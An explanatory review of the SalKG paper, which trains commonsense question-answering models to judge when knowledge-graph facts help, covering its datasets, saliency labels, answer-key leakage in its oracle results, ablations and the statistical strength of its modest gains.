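# Xiang Ren and SalKG: training question-answering models on knowledge-graph explanations

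## What problem does SalKG address?

*SalKG* is a machine-learning paper about models that answer questions using related facts from a knowledge graph, a store of facts that each link two concepts by a named relation. These facts help on some questions but mislead the model on others, and the paper proposes a way to train the model to recognize when they help. Aaron Chan, Jiashu Xu, Boyuan Long, Soumya Sanyal, Tanishq Gupta and Xiang Ren wrote it at the University of Southern California (USC), Gupta as a remote intern. They released a preprint in April 2021 and published the paper later that year at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

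Ren is an associate professor of computer science at USC and heads its Intelligence and Knowledge Discovery (INK) Research Lab, according to USC Dornsife's *Sean (Xiang) Ren*. On his own page, Ren says his aims include giving models common sense and making them transparent and reliable enough for users to trust. He co-founded the company Sahara AI in 2023, as ETCentric reported in *AI Startup Co-Founded by USC Professor Raises New Funding* (2024).

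### Commonsense questions

The running example in *SalKG* (Chan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) is the question "What kind of store does a merchant have if they sell produce?" The right answer is "market", but nothing in the wording reveals it. A reader has to know that produce means fruit and vegetables and that people sell those at markets. Almost everyone knows this sort of thing, but few people bother to write it down, so Chan and colleagues share the common worry that a language model trained only on text will learn it patchily.

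The task is multiple choice. For a question $q$ and answer choices $a_1, a_2, \dots$ the model gives each pair a plausibility score $\rho(q, a_i)$, and the choice with the highest score is its answer. Chan and colleagues tested their method on three public sets of such questions:

| Test set | Questions | Choices per question | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 12,102 | 5 | 88.9% |
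| OpenBookQA | 5,957 | 4 | about 92% |
| CODAH | 2,801 | 4 | 95.3% |

OpenBookQA is modeled on an open-book science exam. In *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?*, Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues (2018) had crowd workers write questions that require one fact from a "book" of 1,326 elementary science facts, plus some everyday knowledge. For example, to see that a steel spoon lets more heat through than a pair of jeans, one needs the book's fact that metal conducts heat and the everyday knowledge that steel is a metal. The dataset has 4,957 training questions, 500 development questions and 500 test questions.

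*CODAH* consists of sentence completions that people wrote to be difficult for the language model BERT. Chen, D'Arcy and colleagues (2019) showed the writers, mostly computer science students, how BERT answered each draft, and gave extra credit for valid questions it got wrong. In one item, a man on a first date wants to break the ice. The right completion is that he made a corny joke, and a wrong one has him throwing the ice at the wall. Even so, BERT reached 52.2%, compared with 25% for guessing, when Chen and colleagues trained and tested it on the answer choices alone, with the questions left blank. Part of any score on such a test comes from telling sensible sentences from silly ones, and it is hard to see how a store of facts about the question could help with that.

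CommonsenseQA is the largest dataset, and Chan and colleagues did most of their work on it. It also has an unusual feature that matters for any model that uses a knowledge graph.

### ConceptNet, and a test built out of it

The knowledge graph used throughout is ConceptNet, which Speer, Chin and Havasi (2016) describe in *ConceptNet 5.5* as a graph of words and phrases joined by labelled links, such as (dog, HasA, tail) or (car, UsedFor, driving). It has over 21 million links between more than 8 million nodes in many languages, with a core of 36 relations. Its facts come from volunteers, online games designed to collect common knowledge, and existing resources such as Wiktionary. A node usually represents a word in all its meanings, so "lead" the metal and "lead" the verb share a node.

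Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018) built the questions in *CommonsenseQA* from this same graph. They took a source concept, for example "river", and three target concepts that ConceptNet links to it by the same relation, here the places "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley". A crowd worker then wrote three questions about rivers, each with a different target as its answer. The worker also added a fourth choice that has the same relation to "river" in ConceptNet, and made up a fifth.

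So for a typical question, ConceptNet contains the same direct link from the source concept to the right answer and to three of the wrong ones. That link can expose the human-written choice, but it can't distinguish between the other four. The maintainers of TAU NLP's official *CommonsenseQA LeaderBoard* warn that models using ConceptNet may be able to filter out the human-written choice, reducing the options from five to four. Longer chains of facts may still separate the remaining choices, and a graph can help for legitimate reasons. But a gain from ConceptNet on this test is weaker evidence of commonsense reasoning than the same gain on a test unconnected to the graph.

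The answers to the official test questions are not public, so researchers needed a test they could score themselves. In *KagNet*, an earlier paper from Ren's lab, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2019) set aside 1,241 of the official training questions as a test set, leaving 8,500 for training and the usual 1,221 for development. Chan and colleagues used this "in-house" split for their main results.

### How a graph-augmented model answers

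A text-only model, which Chan and colleagues call "No-KG", encodes the question and one answer choice with a pre-trained language model (BERT or its larger successor RoBERTa) and scores the result. A graph-augmented model does the same with a knowledge graph as a second input, and it repeats the procedure for every answer choice.

The process begins by matching words to concepts. For the question "What would you put in a teakettle?" and the choice "water", the matched concepts are "put", "teakettle" and "water". Software reduces words to their dictionary form and drops very common ones, but the matching is crude. Lin and colleagues give the example of a question containing "what sort of pain", where simple matching picks up "sort" as a concept.

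The program then retrieves only part of the knowledge graph, because feeding the model millions of facts would be impractical. Depending on the design, it collects either the neighbours of the matched concepts or the chains of up to two links that connect a question concept to an answer concept. Most of the retrieved concepts appear in neither the question nor the answer. In one of Chan and colleagues' set-ups on CommonsenseQA, the retrieved graph averaged more than 120 nodes, and only about an eighth of them were concepts from the question or the answer.

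The text encoder then turns the question and answer choice into one vector, and a component called the graph encoder turns the retrieved facts into another. The graph encoder first makes a vector for each node or each path, and then it has to pool them into one. It does this by attention, which is a weighted average whose weights the model learns to compute. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Connecting the Dots*, write this step, for a model that works with paths, as

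$$\mathbf{k} = \sum_{p} \alpha_p \mathbf{p}, \qquad \alpha_p = \frac{\exp(\hat{\alpha}_p)}{\sum_{p'} \exp(\hat{\alpha}_{p'})}$$

where $\mathbf{p}$ is the vector for path $p$, $\alpha_p$ is its attention weight, and $\mathbf{k}$ is the vector for the whole graph. The raw score $\hat{\alpha}_p$ comes from comparing the path with the text vector, so the same path can count for a lot in one question and for little in another.

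Finally, the model concatenates the text and graph vectors, and a small network turns the result into the plausibility score. The only training signal is how much probability the model gives the right choice compared with the others.

Chan and colleagues tried three graph encoders, including MHGRN, a node-based encoder that Feng, Chen and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Scalable Multi-Hop Relational Reasoning for Knowledge-Aware Question Answering*. MHGRN updates each node's vector with information from nodes several links away, then pools the nodes. When retrieving the graph, Feng and colleagues added only the concepts on two-link paths between matched concepts, whereas Chan and colleagues describe taking every direct neighbour, which would generally give a bigger and noisier graph.

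RN (Relation Network) encodes each path as a vector built from its two end concepts and the relations between them, ignoring the concept in the middle. PathGen also works with paths, but Wang and colleagues built it to deal with gaps in ConceptNet. For instance, the graph had no link marking a cave as a geological feature, a fact that would help a model answer where fungus grows. So they trained the language model GPT-2 on chains of ConceptNet facts until it could write a plausible chain between any two concepts. Chan and colleagues, however, describe the paths they gave both encoders as two-link paths taken from ConceptNet.

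MHGRN and PathGen came from Ren's lab. So did KagNet, an earlier path-based model that Chan and colleagues did not use as an encoder. RN came from elsewhere and was originally a model for answering questions about images. SalKG is therefore largely meant to fix faults in the lab's own earlier designs.

### Two faults

The first fault is that a graph-augmented model always uses the graph. Lin and colleagues found more than one ConceptNet concept in over 98% of question-answer pairs, so the model nearly always has something to look up, whether or not it is relevant to the answer. Chan and colleagues give an example where it is not relevant. The question is where soldiers who are not deployed eat their food, and the right answer is a military base. For the wrong choice "neighbor's house", the graph offers paths to "house" from "soldier", "eat" and "food". Each link may be true, but together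 they make a wrong answer look well connected.

Attention cannot turn the graph off in such a case. The weights in the formula above add up to one whatever the paths contain, so the model can shift weight between paths but cannot set all the weights to zero. In principle the scoring network could learn to discount the graph vector when it is unhelpful, but the training includes no signal for when that is.

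Chan and colleagues compared a text-only BERT model with its graph-augmented counterpart, PathGen, on CommonsenseQA, using a single run of each. Both models were right on 46.01% of questions and both were wrong on 33.92%. Only the graph-augmented model was right on 10.64%, and only the text-only model on 9.43%. Adding the graph therefore raised accuracy by only about one point, even though it was accompanied by a change in correctness, for better or worse, on about 20% of questions. The 9.43% is probably an overestimate of how often the graph itself caused an error, because any two models trained separately will disagree on some questions.

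The second fault is in how the model learns which parts of the graph to use. Even when a graph is useful, most of it usually isn't, and attention is supposed to pick out the useful parts. But the model learns its attention weights only from the final answer. If it picks "market" for the merchant question, training reinforces whatever weights it used, including those on irrelevant nodes. With 8,500 training questions and over a hundred nodes in a typical graph, many different weightings could fit the training answers about equally well. Chan and colleagues argue that attention trained this way is more likely to rely on accidental patterns that fail on new questions. So far this is only a plausible argument, and their case for it rests on whether teaching the model directly where to attend improves accuracy.

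### Attention and saliency

Teaching the model which facts to use requires a record of which facts are useful. One possible source is the model's attention weights. Lin and colleagues presented KagNet's attention scores as making the model "transparent and interpretable". In their example, a question asks what you fill with ink to write on A4 paper, and the top-scoring paths link "ink" to "fountain pen". Feng and colleagues also used MHGRN's attention to identify a path as the evidence for an answer.

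These attention weights are a problematic training target because they come from the model being trained. If the model relies on the wrong nodes, it will give those nodes high weights, and training it to match them would only reinforce the error. Chan and colleagues distinguish attention, which shows what the model already used, from saliency, which indicates what it *should* use. A saliency score measures how much an input moves the model towards the correct answer. One way to compute it is to delete a node and measure how far the probability of the correct answer falls.

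Chan and colleagues had some support for preferring saliency. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) argued that people who read attention weights as explanations usually want to know which inputs mattered most to a prediction, and that saliency methods suit that purpose better. Their argument is about explaining the prediction a model made, whether right or wrong. Chan and colleagues instead measured everything against the correct answer, which lets them say what a model should use.

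"Should" is still a strong word, because the score depends on a particular trained model. It identifies what pushed that model towards the right answer, which may differ from what a person would cite. In the merchant example, the nodes "market", "produce" and "merchant" are marked as useful, while "store" and "shop" are marked as not useful, though the question is about a kind of store. The text encoder may have already captured this, leaving the graph nothing to add, or the label may be a quirk of the model, but the example alone isn't enough to tell.

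Measuring against the correct answer also means that the score can be computed for training questions but not for new ones, whose answers are not yet known. To benefit at test time, a model must therefore learn to predict, from the question and the graph alone, which facts would help.

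## How are the explanations made, and how does the model learn from them?

Chan and colleagues make explanations at two levels. A coarse explanation is a single yes-or-no label for the whole graph, and a fine explanation is a set of yes-or-no labels for the nodes or paths inside it. They get both kinds of label by converting saliency scores to 1 (useful) or 0 (not useful). They reason that a model can predict a binary label more easily than an exact score. A 0 can also serve as a mask that switches off part of the graph.

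### Coarse explanations

To label a graph, Chan and colleagues train a text-only model and a graph-augmented model separately and compare the probabilities they give to each answer choice. Writing these as $p_{\text{text}}$ and $p_{\text{KG}}$, the coarse saliency score for a choice $a_i$ is

$$s_c(a_i) = \begin{cases} p_{\text{KG}}(a_i) - p_{\text{text}}(a_i) & \text{if } a_i \text{ is correct} \\ p_{\text{text}}(a_i) - p_{\text{KG}}(a_i) & \text{if } a_i \text{ is wrong} \end{cases}$$

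The score is positive when the graph-augmented model gives more probability to a correct choice, or less to a wrong one, than the text-only model does. The label is 1 if the score is above 0.01 and 0 otherwise, so a tiny improvement is labeled 0. Each answer choice has its own retrieved graph and therefore its own label, so a CommonsenseQA question has five labels, which can differ.

The two models are trained separately, so a label of 1 means only that the graph-augmented model did better on that choice, which may have been partly luck. A more direct test would keep the graph-augmented model and replace its graph vector with zeros. Chan and colleagues tried this, but the resulting labels were less useful for training. They attribute this to the zero vector lacking information about how to answer without a graph, which a trained text-only model has. That is a sensible engineering reason,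 but comparing separate models ties the label less closely to the graph's contents.

### Fine explanations

Fine explanations need only the graph-augmented model. Their units are the parts of the graph that each graph encoder pools, which are nodes for MHGRN and paths for PathGen and RN. Chan and colleagues compute a raw score $\phi(u)$ for each unit $u$ in one of two ways.

The first, leave-one-out occlusion, deletes the unit from the graph $G$ and records the fall in probability:

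$$\phi(u) = p_{\text{KG}}(G) - p_{\text{KG}}(G \setminus u)$$

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky introduced the method in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016). They erased words from film reviews and measured how a model's predictions changed. Some words had negative scores because the model did better without them. One was "bonehead" in the strongly positive review "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer".

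Occlusion has two weaknesses. If two paths carry the same information, removing either one changes little, so both can look useless. And as Bastings and Filippova point out, the probability may fall because the altered input is unlike anything in the training data, rather than because the missing part was important.

The second method is gradient-times-input. If $\mathbf{u}$ is the unit's vector, the score is

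$$\phi(u) = \mathbf{u} \cdot \frac{\partial p_{\text{KG}}}{\partial \mathbf{u}}$$

The gradient measures how quickly the probability changes as each number in the vector changes. Multiplying the gradient by the vector estimates the unit's contribution, and this estimate would be exact if the model were linear. The path encoders take concepts and relations as separate inputs, so Chan and colleagues score a path by adding up the scores of its parts.

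In *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*, Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014) used this kind of score to pick out important sentences in film reviews. When they kept at most a fifth of the sentences, a separate classifier labelled 82.84% of reviews correctly, compared with 83.04% for full reviews and 73.20% for randomly chosen sentences. They ignored the sign of the score, which Chan and colleagues need to tell helpful units from harmful ones.

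The next step takes account of whether the answer choice is correct:

$$s_f(u) = \begin{cases} \phi(u) & \text{if } a_i \text{ is correct} \\ -\phi(u) & \text{if } a_i \text{ is wrong} \end{cases}$$

Suppose removing a node lowers a choice's probability from 0.40 to 0.30. The raw score is 0.10, which stays positive if the choice is correct and becomes −0.10 if it is wrong, because the node was making a wrong answer look better. (For the gradient method, the paper's appendix also builds this reversal into $\phi$. Applying it twice would cancel it out, so presumably the researchers applied it once.)

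Chan and colleagues then rank the units in each graph and label the top 10% as useful, which is 12 nodes in a graph of 120. Because this cutoff is relative, every graph has some units labeled useful, even if its coarse label is 0 or all its units are harmful.

Nodes labeled useful were more likely than others to be concepts from the question or the answer choice. With BERT, MHGRN and the gradient method, question concepts made up 16.84% of the useful nodes and 10.79% of the others, while answer concepts made up 10.00% and 6.06%. Coarse labels showed no such pattern. Graphs with a label of 1 were almost the same as the rest in size, density of links and share of question concepts, so a model can't rely on simple features like these to predict the label.

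### Oracle models

Before training a model to predict explanations, Chan and colleagues tested how much it would gain from being given them. Their oracle models receive explanations computed from the correct answers, even on test questions.

For each answer choice, the coarse oracle uses the graph-augmented model's prediction if the label is 1 and the text-only model's if it is 0. It needs no further training. For the fine oracle, Chan and colleagues trained a new graph-augmented model and multiplied its attention weights by the fine labels, so that only the top 10% of units could affect the answer. The hybrid oracle works like the coarse one but chooses between the text-only model and the fine oracle.

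With BERT and PathGen, Chan and colleagues report these results on CommonsenseQA:

| Model | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Text-only | 55.44% |
| Graph-augmented | 56.65% |
| Average of the two models' predictions | 57.45% |
| Coarse oracle | 68.57% |
| Fine oracle (either scoring method) | 79.61% |
| Hybrid oracle, occlusion | 88.96% |
| Hybrid oracle, gradient | 90.49% |

The hybrid oracle does about as well as people, who score 88.9%, while the ordinary text-only and graph-augmented models get little more than half the questions right. Chan and colleagues present the oracle scores as upper bounds on how much explanations can help, and as a reason to train models to predict the explanations. But much of the oracle's improvement may come from the correct answer leaking into the labels.

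The invented example below shows the leak. A question has choices a, b and c, and the first two rows give the two models' probabilities.

| | a | b | c | Answer given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only model | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.25 | b |
| Graph-augmented model | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.45 | c |
| Coarse oracle if a is correct | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.25 | a |
| Coarse oracle if b is correct | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.25 | b |
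| Coarse oracle if c is correct | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.45 | c |

If a is correct, both models are wrong. For a, the graph-augmented model gives a higher probability than the text-only model does, so the label is 1 and the oracle uses the graph-augmented model's 0.40. For b, a wrong choice, the graph-augmented model gives the lower probability, so the label is again 1 and the oracle uses that model's 0.15. For c, also a wrong choice, the graph-augmented model gives the higher probability, so the label is 0 and the oracle uses the text-only model's 0.25. The choice with the highest probability is now a.

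Apart from the 0.01 margin, the oracle takes the higher of the two models' probabilities for the correct choice and the lower for every wrong one, so its answer changes with the answer key. Averaging the two models doesn't use the key and also gets this question right, giving 0.375, 0.275 and 0.35, which favours a. But the average would still favour a if another choice were correct.

The real results show the same effect. For 66.08% of the test questions, at least one of the two models was right (the paper's table calls this row "At Least One Incorrect", a misprint). A method that chose one model for each question could score no higher. The coarse oracle scored 68.57%, so out of 1,241 questions it must have correctly answered at least 31 that both models got wrong. Chan and colleagues correctly attribute the difference to choosing a model separately for each answer choice, but the oracle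 can do this so reliably only because its labels come from the answer key.

The coarse labels contain more information than one would expect from the oracle's score. A choice's label and the two models' probabilities for it are enough to work out whether the choice is correct, provided the probabilities differ by more than 0.01. If the graph-augmented model gave the higher probability, a label of 1 means the choice is correct and 0 means it is wrong. If it gave the lower one, the meanings are reversed. Predicting these labels perfectly would be about as hard as answering the questions perfectly, so the jump from 57% to 69% is a poor guide to what a model could gain by learning to predict them.

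The leak also affected the choice of the 0.01 threshold. Chan and colleagues tried five values from 0.01 to 0.05 and chose the one that made the coarse oracle most accurate on the development questions. Raising the threshold can only stop the oracle from taking the more favourable of two probabilities. The lowest value was therefore bound to do at least as well as the others, regardless of which labels a model could best learn from.

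The leak is less obvious in the fine oracle. Its labels keep the units that raise the probability of the correct choice and those that lower the probability of wrong ones. Masking the rest tends to leave the correct choice with evidence for it and the wrong choices with evidence against them.

Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, proved that explanations computed from the true label can leak it, so much that the selected inputs predict the label better than all the inputs together. In their example, a hospital note says that a patient "denies chest pain". If the explanation leaves out "denies", a patient with a 55% chance of readmission may appear to have an 80% chance. On three clinical datasets, many of the seven common explanation methods they tested selected inputs that predicted the label better than the full set did, which they attribute mainly to leakage.

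A model trained on masked inputs can also learn to infer the label from which inputs are missing, as Jethani and colleagues note. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves an extreme case, in which a model that selects features can encode the class in its choice of a single feature, provided that the inputs fully determine the class and there are at least as many features as classes. The fine oracle trains on masked graphs, so it could in principle use both the selected evidence and the pattern of the mask.

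But the leak does not guarantee a high score. With RoBERTa, RN and occlusion, the fine oracle reached only 68.41% on CommonsenseQA, below the ordinary graph-augmented model's 71.07%. Losing 90% of the paths probably hurt accuracy more than the hints helped. The choice of scoring method also mattered a lot. Chan and colleagues write that the gradient method did better with MHGRN and occlusion did better with RN, but their fine-oracle figures on CommonsenseQA show the reverse. With BERT and MHGRN, for example, occlusion scored 91.06% and the gradient method 74.86%.

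### Training a model to predict the explanations

SalKG's own test results do not suffer from this leak, because SalKG uses explanations only in training. Chan and colleagues compute them for the training questions and then train the model on two objectives at once:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{sal}}$$

The task loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the usual penalty for giving the correct answer too little probability. The saliency loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sal}}$ penalizes the model for predicting the explanation badly, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this second penalty. The three versions of SalKG differ in what they predict and how they use the prediction.

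**SalKG-Coarse** keeps the text-only and graph-augmented models frozen and adds a third model, the saliency predictor, which has the same design as the graph-augmented one. For each answer choice, the predictor outputs a number $\hat{y}_c$ between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the coarse label is 1. SalKG-Coarse uses this number to mix the frozen models' predictions:

$$F_c = \hat{y}_c F_{\text{KG}} + (1 - \hat{y}_c) F_{\text{text}}$$

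The saliency loss is cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes most heavily. The labels may cause difficulty because they come from the questions on which the two frozen models were trained. Both models are likely to be more confident and accurate on those questions than on new ones, so the pattern of labels may differ between training and testing.

Because the mix can vary from choice to choice, it can also introduce mistakes. Suppose the text-only model scores two choices 0.40 and 0.35, and the graph-augmented model scores them 0.50 and 0.45, so both score the first higher. If the predictor uses the text-only score for the first choice and the graph-augmented score for the second, it will select the second, 0.45 to 0.40. Chan and colleagues treat SalKG-Coarse as having no influence on questions that both models get right or both get wrong, but that would be true only if it used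 the same mix for every choice.

Ren and his coauthors broke down a single run with BERT and PathGen to show why SalKG-Coarse beats the two models it combines, but it did not beat both of them in that run. It scored 56.65%, the same as the graph-augmented model alone and slightly less than the simple average of the two.

**SalKG-Fine** is a single graph-augmented model whose attention weights serve as the predicted explanation. Its saliency loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The loss compares all the attention weights in a graph with the fine labels at once. The labels are zeros and ones while the weights add up to one, so the natural target is an equal share for each useful unit. If 12 nodes carry the label 1, each gets a twelfth. Training pushes attention towards the useful units, but SalKG-Fine still has to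 use the graph on every question.

**SalKG-Hybrid** is meant to remove that limitation. It works like SalKG-Coarse, with a saliency predictor and a cross-entropy loss, but mixes the text-only model with SalKG-Fine instead of the ordinary graph-augmented model. Chan and colleagues define its labels by whether the fine *oracle* did better than the text-only model on each choice, even though SalKG-Hybrid mixes in SalKG-Fine. If the training followed that definition, the labels would probably overstate how often the graph helps, since the fine oracle benefits from the answer key and SalKG-Fine does not.

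### Testing the design choices

Chan and colleagues used BERT to compare several versions of the design on the CommonsenseQA development questions. Each variant in the table changes one part of the standard version above it.

| Version | MHGRN | PathGen |
|---|---|---|
| **SalKG-Coarse** | 59.49% | 60.72% |
| Coarse labels from gradient method | 56.84% | 56.18% |
| Coarse labels from occlusion | 57.60% | 56.32% |
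| **SalKG-Fine** (occlusion) | 57.28% | 59.13% |
| Fine labels from gradient method | 56.05% | 58.80% |
| Separate loss for each attention weight | 50.83% | 55.15% |
| Random pruning of the graph | 50.61% | 54.10% |
| Rule-based pruning of the graph | 50.72% | 50.53% |
| **SalKG-Hybrid** (occlusion) | 59.92% | 60.88% |
| Fine labels from gradient method | 60.17% | 59.71% |

The coarse results support comparing two trained models instead of zeroing the graph vector, with a difference of more than four points for PathGen. The choice between occlusion and gradients matters less here than it did for the oracles. For SalKG-Fine, occlusion is ahead by 1.23 points with MHGRN, where each result has a standard deviation of about one point. With PathGen its lead is only 0.33 points, which is small compared with the variation between runs. For SalKG-Hybrid, the better method depends on the encoder.

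Replacing KL divergence with a separate binary loss for each attention weight lowered SalKG-Fine's score by between four and six and a half points. Chan and colleagues conclude that the weights depend too much on one another to train separately. The binary loss also has an arithmetic problem, because its target for every useful unit is 1 but the weights must sum to 1. If 12 units are useful, their weights cannot all be close to 1.

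The pruning results are harder to interpret. In one variant, Chan and colleagues removed units from the graph at random. In the other, they kept only concepts mentioned in the question or answer choice, or paths made up entirely of such concepts. Both variants did much worse than SalKG-Fine, and the researchers take this as evidence for training on saliency and answers together. But the variants use different labels from SalKG-Fine and also delete units, while SalKG-Fine only reduces their weight, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

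### Computing cost

SalKG takes much more computation than an ordinary graph-augmented model. The full procedure trains the text-only and graph-augmented models, computes the explanations, and then trains the Coarse, Fine and Hybrid versions. Chan and colleagues ran each experiment on one NVIDIA Quadro RTX 8000 graphics processor.

Occlusion takes a lot of computation because a graph with $n$ units requires $n + 1$ passes through the model, one with the full graph and one with each unit removed. The 8,500 training questions in CommonsenseQA have 42,500 answer choices, each with its own graph, so at 120 nodes per graph, labelling them all takes more than five million passes. The gradient method needs only one forward and one backward pass per graph, and SalKG-Fine lost little accuracy by using it.

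Chan and colleagues suggest looking for faster approximations and training SalKG-Hybrid in a single step, but neither would remove the extra computation needed to answer a new question. Although answering involves no occlusion, SalKG-Coarse still has to run the text-only model, the graph-augmented model and the saliency predictor, where an ordinary system runs only one model.

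## How large were the gains, and how firm are they?

The best version of SalKG beat the best baseline in all 11 settings of Chan and colleagues' main experiments, by 0.35 to 2.76 percentage points. (A setting is one combination of test set, text encoder and graph encoder.) Chance could explain most of these gains individually, but a gain in all 11 settings is harder to dismiss. The reason for the gains may still not be the one the paper proposes.

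### The experiments

The results of training a neural network depend partly on chance, because a random seed determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. Chan and colleagues therefore trained the text-only and graph-augmented models with three seeds each and averaged the scores. SalKG builds on those models, so Chan and colleagues trained it with three more seeds for each of the original three, for a total of nine runs.

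The baselines were the text-only model, the graph-augmented model and the average of their predictions. Two sets of controls copy SalKG's design and training but replace its labels. The random controls label each graph by coin flip, or label a random 10% of the nodes or paths as useful. The heuristic controls label a graph useful if it contains more concepts from the question and answer choice than the average graph, and label a node useful if it is one of those concepts. Both sets include coarse, fine and hybrid versions.

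| Test set | Text and graph encoder | Best baseline | Best SalKG | Gain | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | BERT, MHGRN | 57.48% (graph-augmented) | 58.70% (Hybrid) | 1.22 | 0.12 |
| CommonsenseQA | RoBERTa, MHGRN | 73.14% (graph-augmented) | 73.64% (Coarse) | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| CommonsenseQA | BERT, PathGen | 57.29% (average) | 59.87% (Hybrid) | 2.58 | 0.07 |
| CommonsenseQA | RoBERTa, PathGen | 72.58% (graph-augmented) | 73.07% (Coarse) | 0.49 | 0.27 |
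| CommonsenseQA | BERT, RN | 56.46% (graph-augmented) | 58.78% (Hybrid) | 2.32 | 0.13 |
| CommonsenseQA | RoBERTa, RN | 71.37% (graph-augmented) | 74.13% (Hybrid) | 2.76 | 0.04 |
| OpenBookQA | RoBERTa, MHGRN | 69.24% (heuristic, coarse) | 70.20% (Hybrid) | 0.96 | 0.29 |
| OpenBookQA | RoBERTa, PathGen | 69.67% (average) | 70.02% (Coarse) | 0.35 | 0.89 |
| OpenBookQA | RoBERTa, RN | 69.40% (average) | 71.29% (Coarse) | 1.89 | 0.0005 |
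| CODAH | RoBERTa, MHGRN | 84.08% (average) | 85.79% (Coarse) | 1.71 | 0.12 |
| CODAH | RoBERTa, PathGen | 84.69% (average) | 85.43% (Coarse) | 0.74 | 0.28 |

The largest gain, quoted in the abstract, is 2.76 points for RoBERTa with RN, or about 34 more correct answers out of 1,241. In their text, Chan and colleagues swap the next two figures, giving 2.58 to BERT with RN and 2.32 to BERT with PathGen. Three of the gains are half a point or less, and the smallest is about two questions out of 500. To save computation, the researchers ran only the first of CODAH's five official folds.

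With RoBERTa, the weakest graph-augmented model tended to gain the most. On CommonsenseQA, RN started behind both MHGRN and PathGen and finished ahead of them. RN also started with the lowest score of the three on OpenBookQA, 66.80%, and again gained the most. Some of the improvement may therefore be SalKG making up for a poor starting model.

The table shows whichever version of SalKG did best on the test questions, which slightly overstates the gains. But SalKG-Coarse alone still beat the best baseline in every setting, by an average of 0.9 points instead of 1.4. SalKG-Hybrid had the largest single gains but lost to the best baseline once, by 0.27 points, on CODAH with PathGen. SalKG-Coarse with RoBERTa and MHGRN also stayed ahead of the text-only and graph-augmented models when Chan and colleagues cut the CommonsenseQA training set to 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% of its size.

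### Could it be chance?

The p-values come from a t-test between the best SalKG version and the best alternative. Each estimates how often a gap at least this large would appear if the two methods were equally good. Two of the 11 p-values fall below the conventional threshold of 0.05, and a third falls below 0.1. If SalKG made no difference, 11 independent tests would produce at least one result below 0.05 about 43% of the time. A strict correction for running 11 tests lowers the threshold to 0.0045, and only the result for OpenBookQA with RN falls below it.

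Even that p-value of 0.0005 is probably too low. The three lowest p-values can be reproduced from the published averages and standard deviations by treating SalKG's nine runs as independent. But the runs fall into three groups of three, and those in each group share the same underlying models. Counting each group as one result raises the p-value to about 0.01.

The t-test also doesn't account for the chance selection of test questions. For a score near 70%, this adds a standard error of about 1.3 points on CommonsenseQA's 1,241 questions and about 2 points on OpenBookQA's 500. Comparing models on the same questions cancels only part of this error.

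The best evidence for a real effect is that SalKG came out ahead in all 11 settings. Many of the settings share a text-only model and a set of test questions, so this is weaker evidence than 11 independent results would be, but a method that did nothing would be unlikely to come out ahead every time.

### Against other people's numbers

Chan and colleagues also compared SalKG with scores from earlier papers, this time averaging over four seeds. On CommonsenseQA with RoBERTa, SalKG-Coarse with MHGRN reached 74.01%, 2.9 points above the published MHGRN score of 71.11%. About two of those points came from the rerun, since the researchers' own run of plain MHGRN had scored 73.14%. For PathGen, the best SalKG version scored 73.03%, 0.35 points above the published 72.68%.

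On OpenBookQA, the published PathGen scored 71.20%, ahead of SalKG-Hybrid with MHGRN (70.75%) and with PathGen (70.00%). Chan and colleagues suggest that they could have tuned their own PathGen better, and its score of 68.40% in the main experiments supports this. SalKG's small gain over PathGen on this test is therefore a gain over a model that was not fully tuned, and it might have been smaller over a better-tuned one. SalKG-Coarse with RN reached 71.29% in the main experiments, about level with the published PathGen.

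The official CommonsenseQA leaderboard gives the most independent check, because people outside the research team hold the answers. Researchers could submit predictions only once every two weeks, according to *GNN is a Counter?* (2021), another paper on graph-augmented question answering. Chan and colleagues entered SalKG-Hybrid with PathGen and a stronger text encoder, ALBERT, and scored 75.9%. An earlier entry with ALBERT and plain PathGen had scored 75.6%. The test has 1,140 questions, so the difference is three or four answers.

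### Why did SalKG-Fine do badly?

SalKG-Fine, which trains the attention weights directly, beat the ordinary graph-augmented model in only two settings, by 0.27 and 0.06 points. With PathGen on OpenBookQA, it scored 51.51%, almost 17 points below the ordinary model.

Chan and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. SalKG-Fine uses the graph on every question and must learn to attend to particular nodes or paths, even on training questions where the graph does not help. They argue that what it learns from those questions does not carry over to new ones. As evidence, they point to SalKG-Hybrid, which can fall back on the text-only model and does much better.

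The recovery is weaker support than it seems. On OpenBookQA with PathGen, SalKG-Hybrid scored 69.80% and the hybrid control with random labels scored 69.53%, even though the control's fine component scored only 55.13%. The text-only model scores 68.73% by itself, so any hybrid that relies heavily on it will appear to recover, however poor its other component is.

The saliency labels themselves may be flawed. In four settings, training attention on randomly chosen nodes or paths worked better than training it on the salient ones. The largest difference was with PathGen on OpenBookQA, where the model scored 55.13% with random labels and 51.51% with saliency labels. With RoBERTa and MHGRN on CommonsenseQA, it scored 73.09% with random labels and 70.00% with saliency labels. If SalKG-Fine's only problem were having to use the graph every time, the random version should have scored no higher.

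The worst result also depends heavily on how the researchers made the labels. They tried several cutoffs for the share of units to call useful, using the best of the three underlying models. These are the test scores with RoBERTa:

| Share labeled useful | CommonsenseQA, MHGRN | CommonsenseQA, PathGen | OpenBookQA, MHGRN | OpenBookQA, PathGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 72.66% | 69.86% | 66.47% | 61.33% |
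| 5% | 72.58% | 71.64% | 69.13% | 64.80% |
| 10% | 73.65% | 71.39% | 65.07% | 51.60% |
| 30% | 71.98% | 69.76% | 63.47% | 61.87% |
| 50% | 72.93% | 71.04% | 63.27% | 63.60% |
| 70% | 72.04% | 70.13% | 65.80% | 64.40% |

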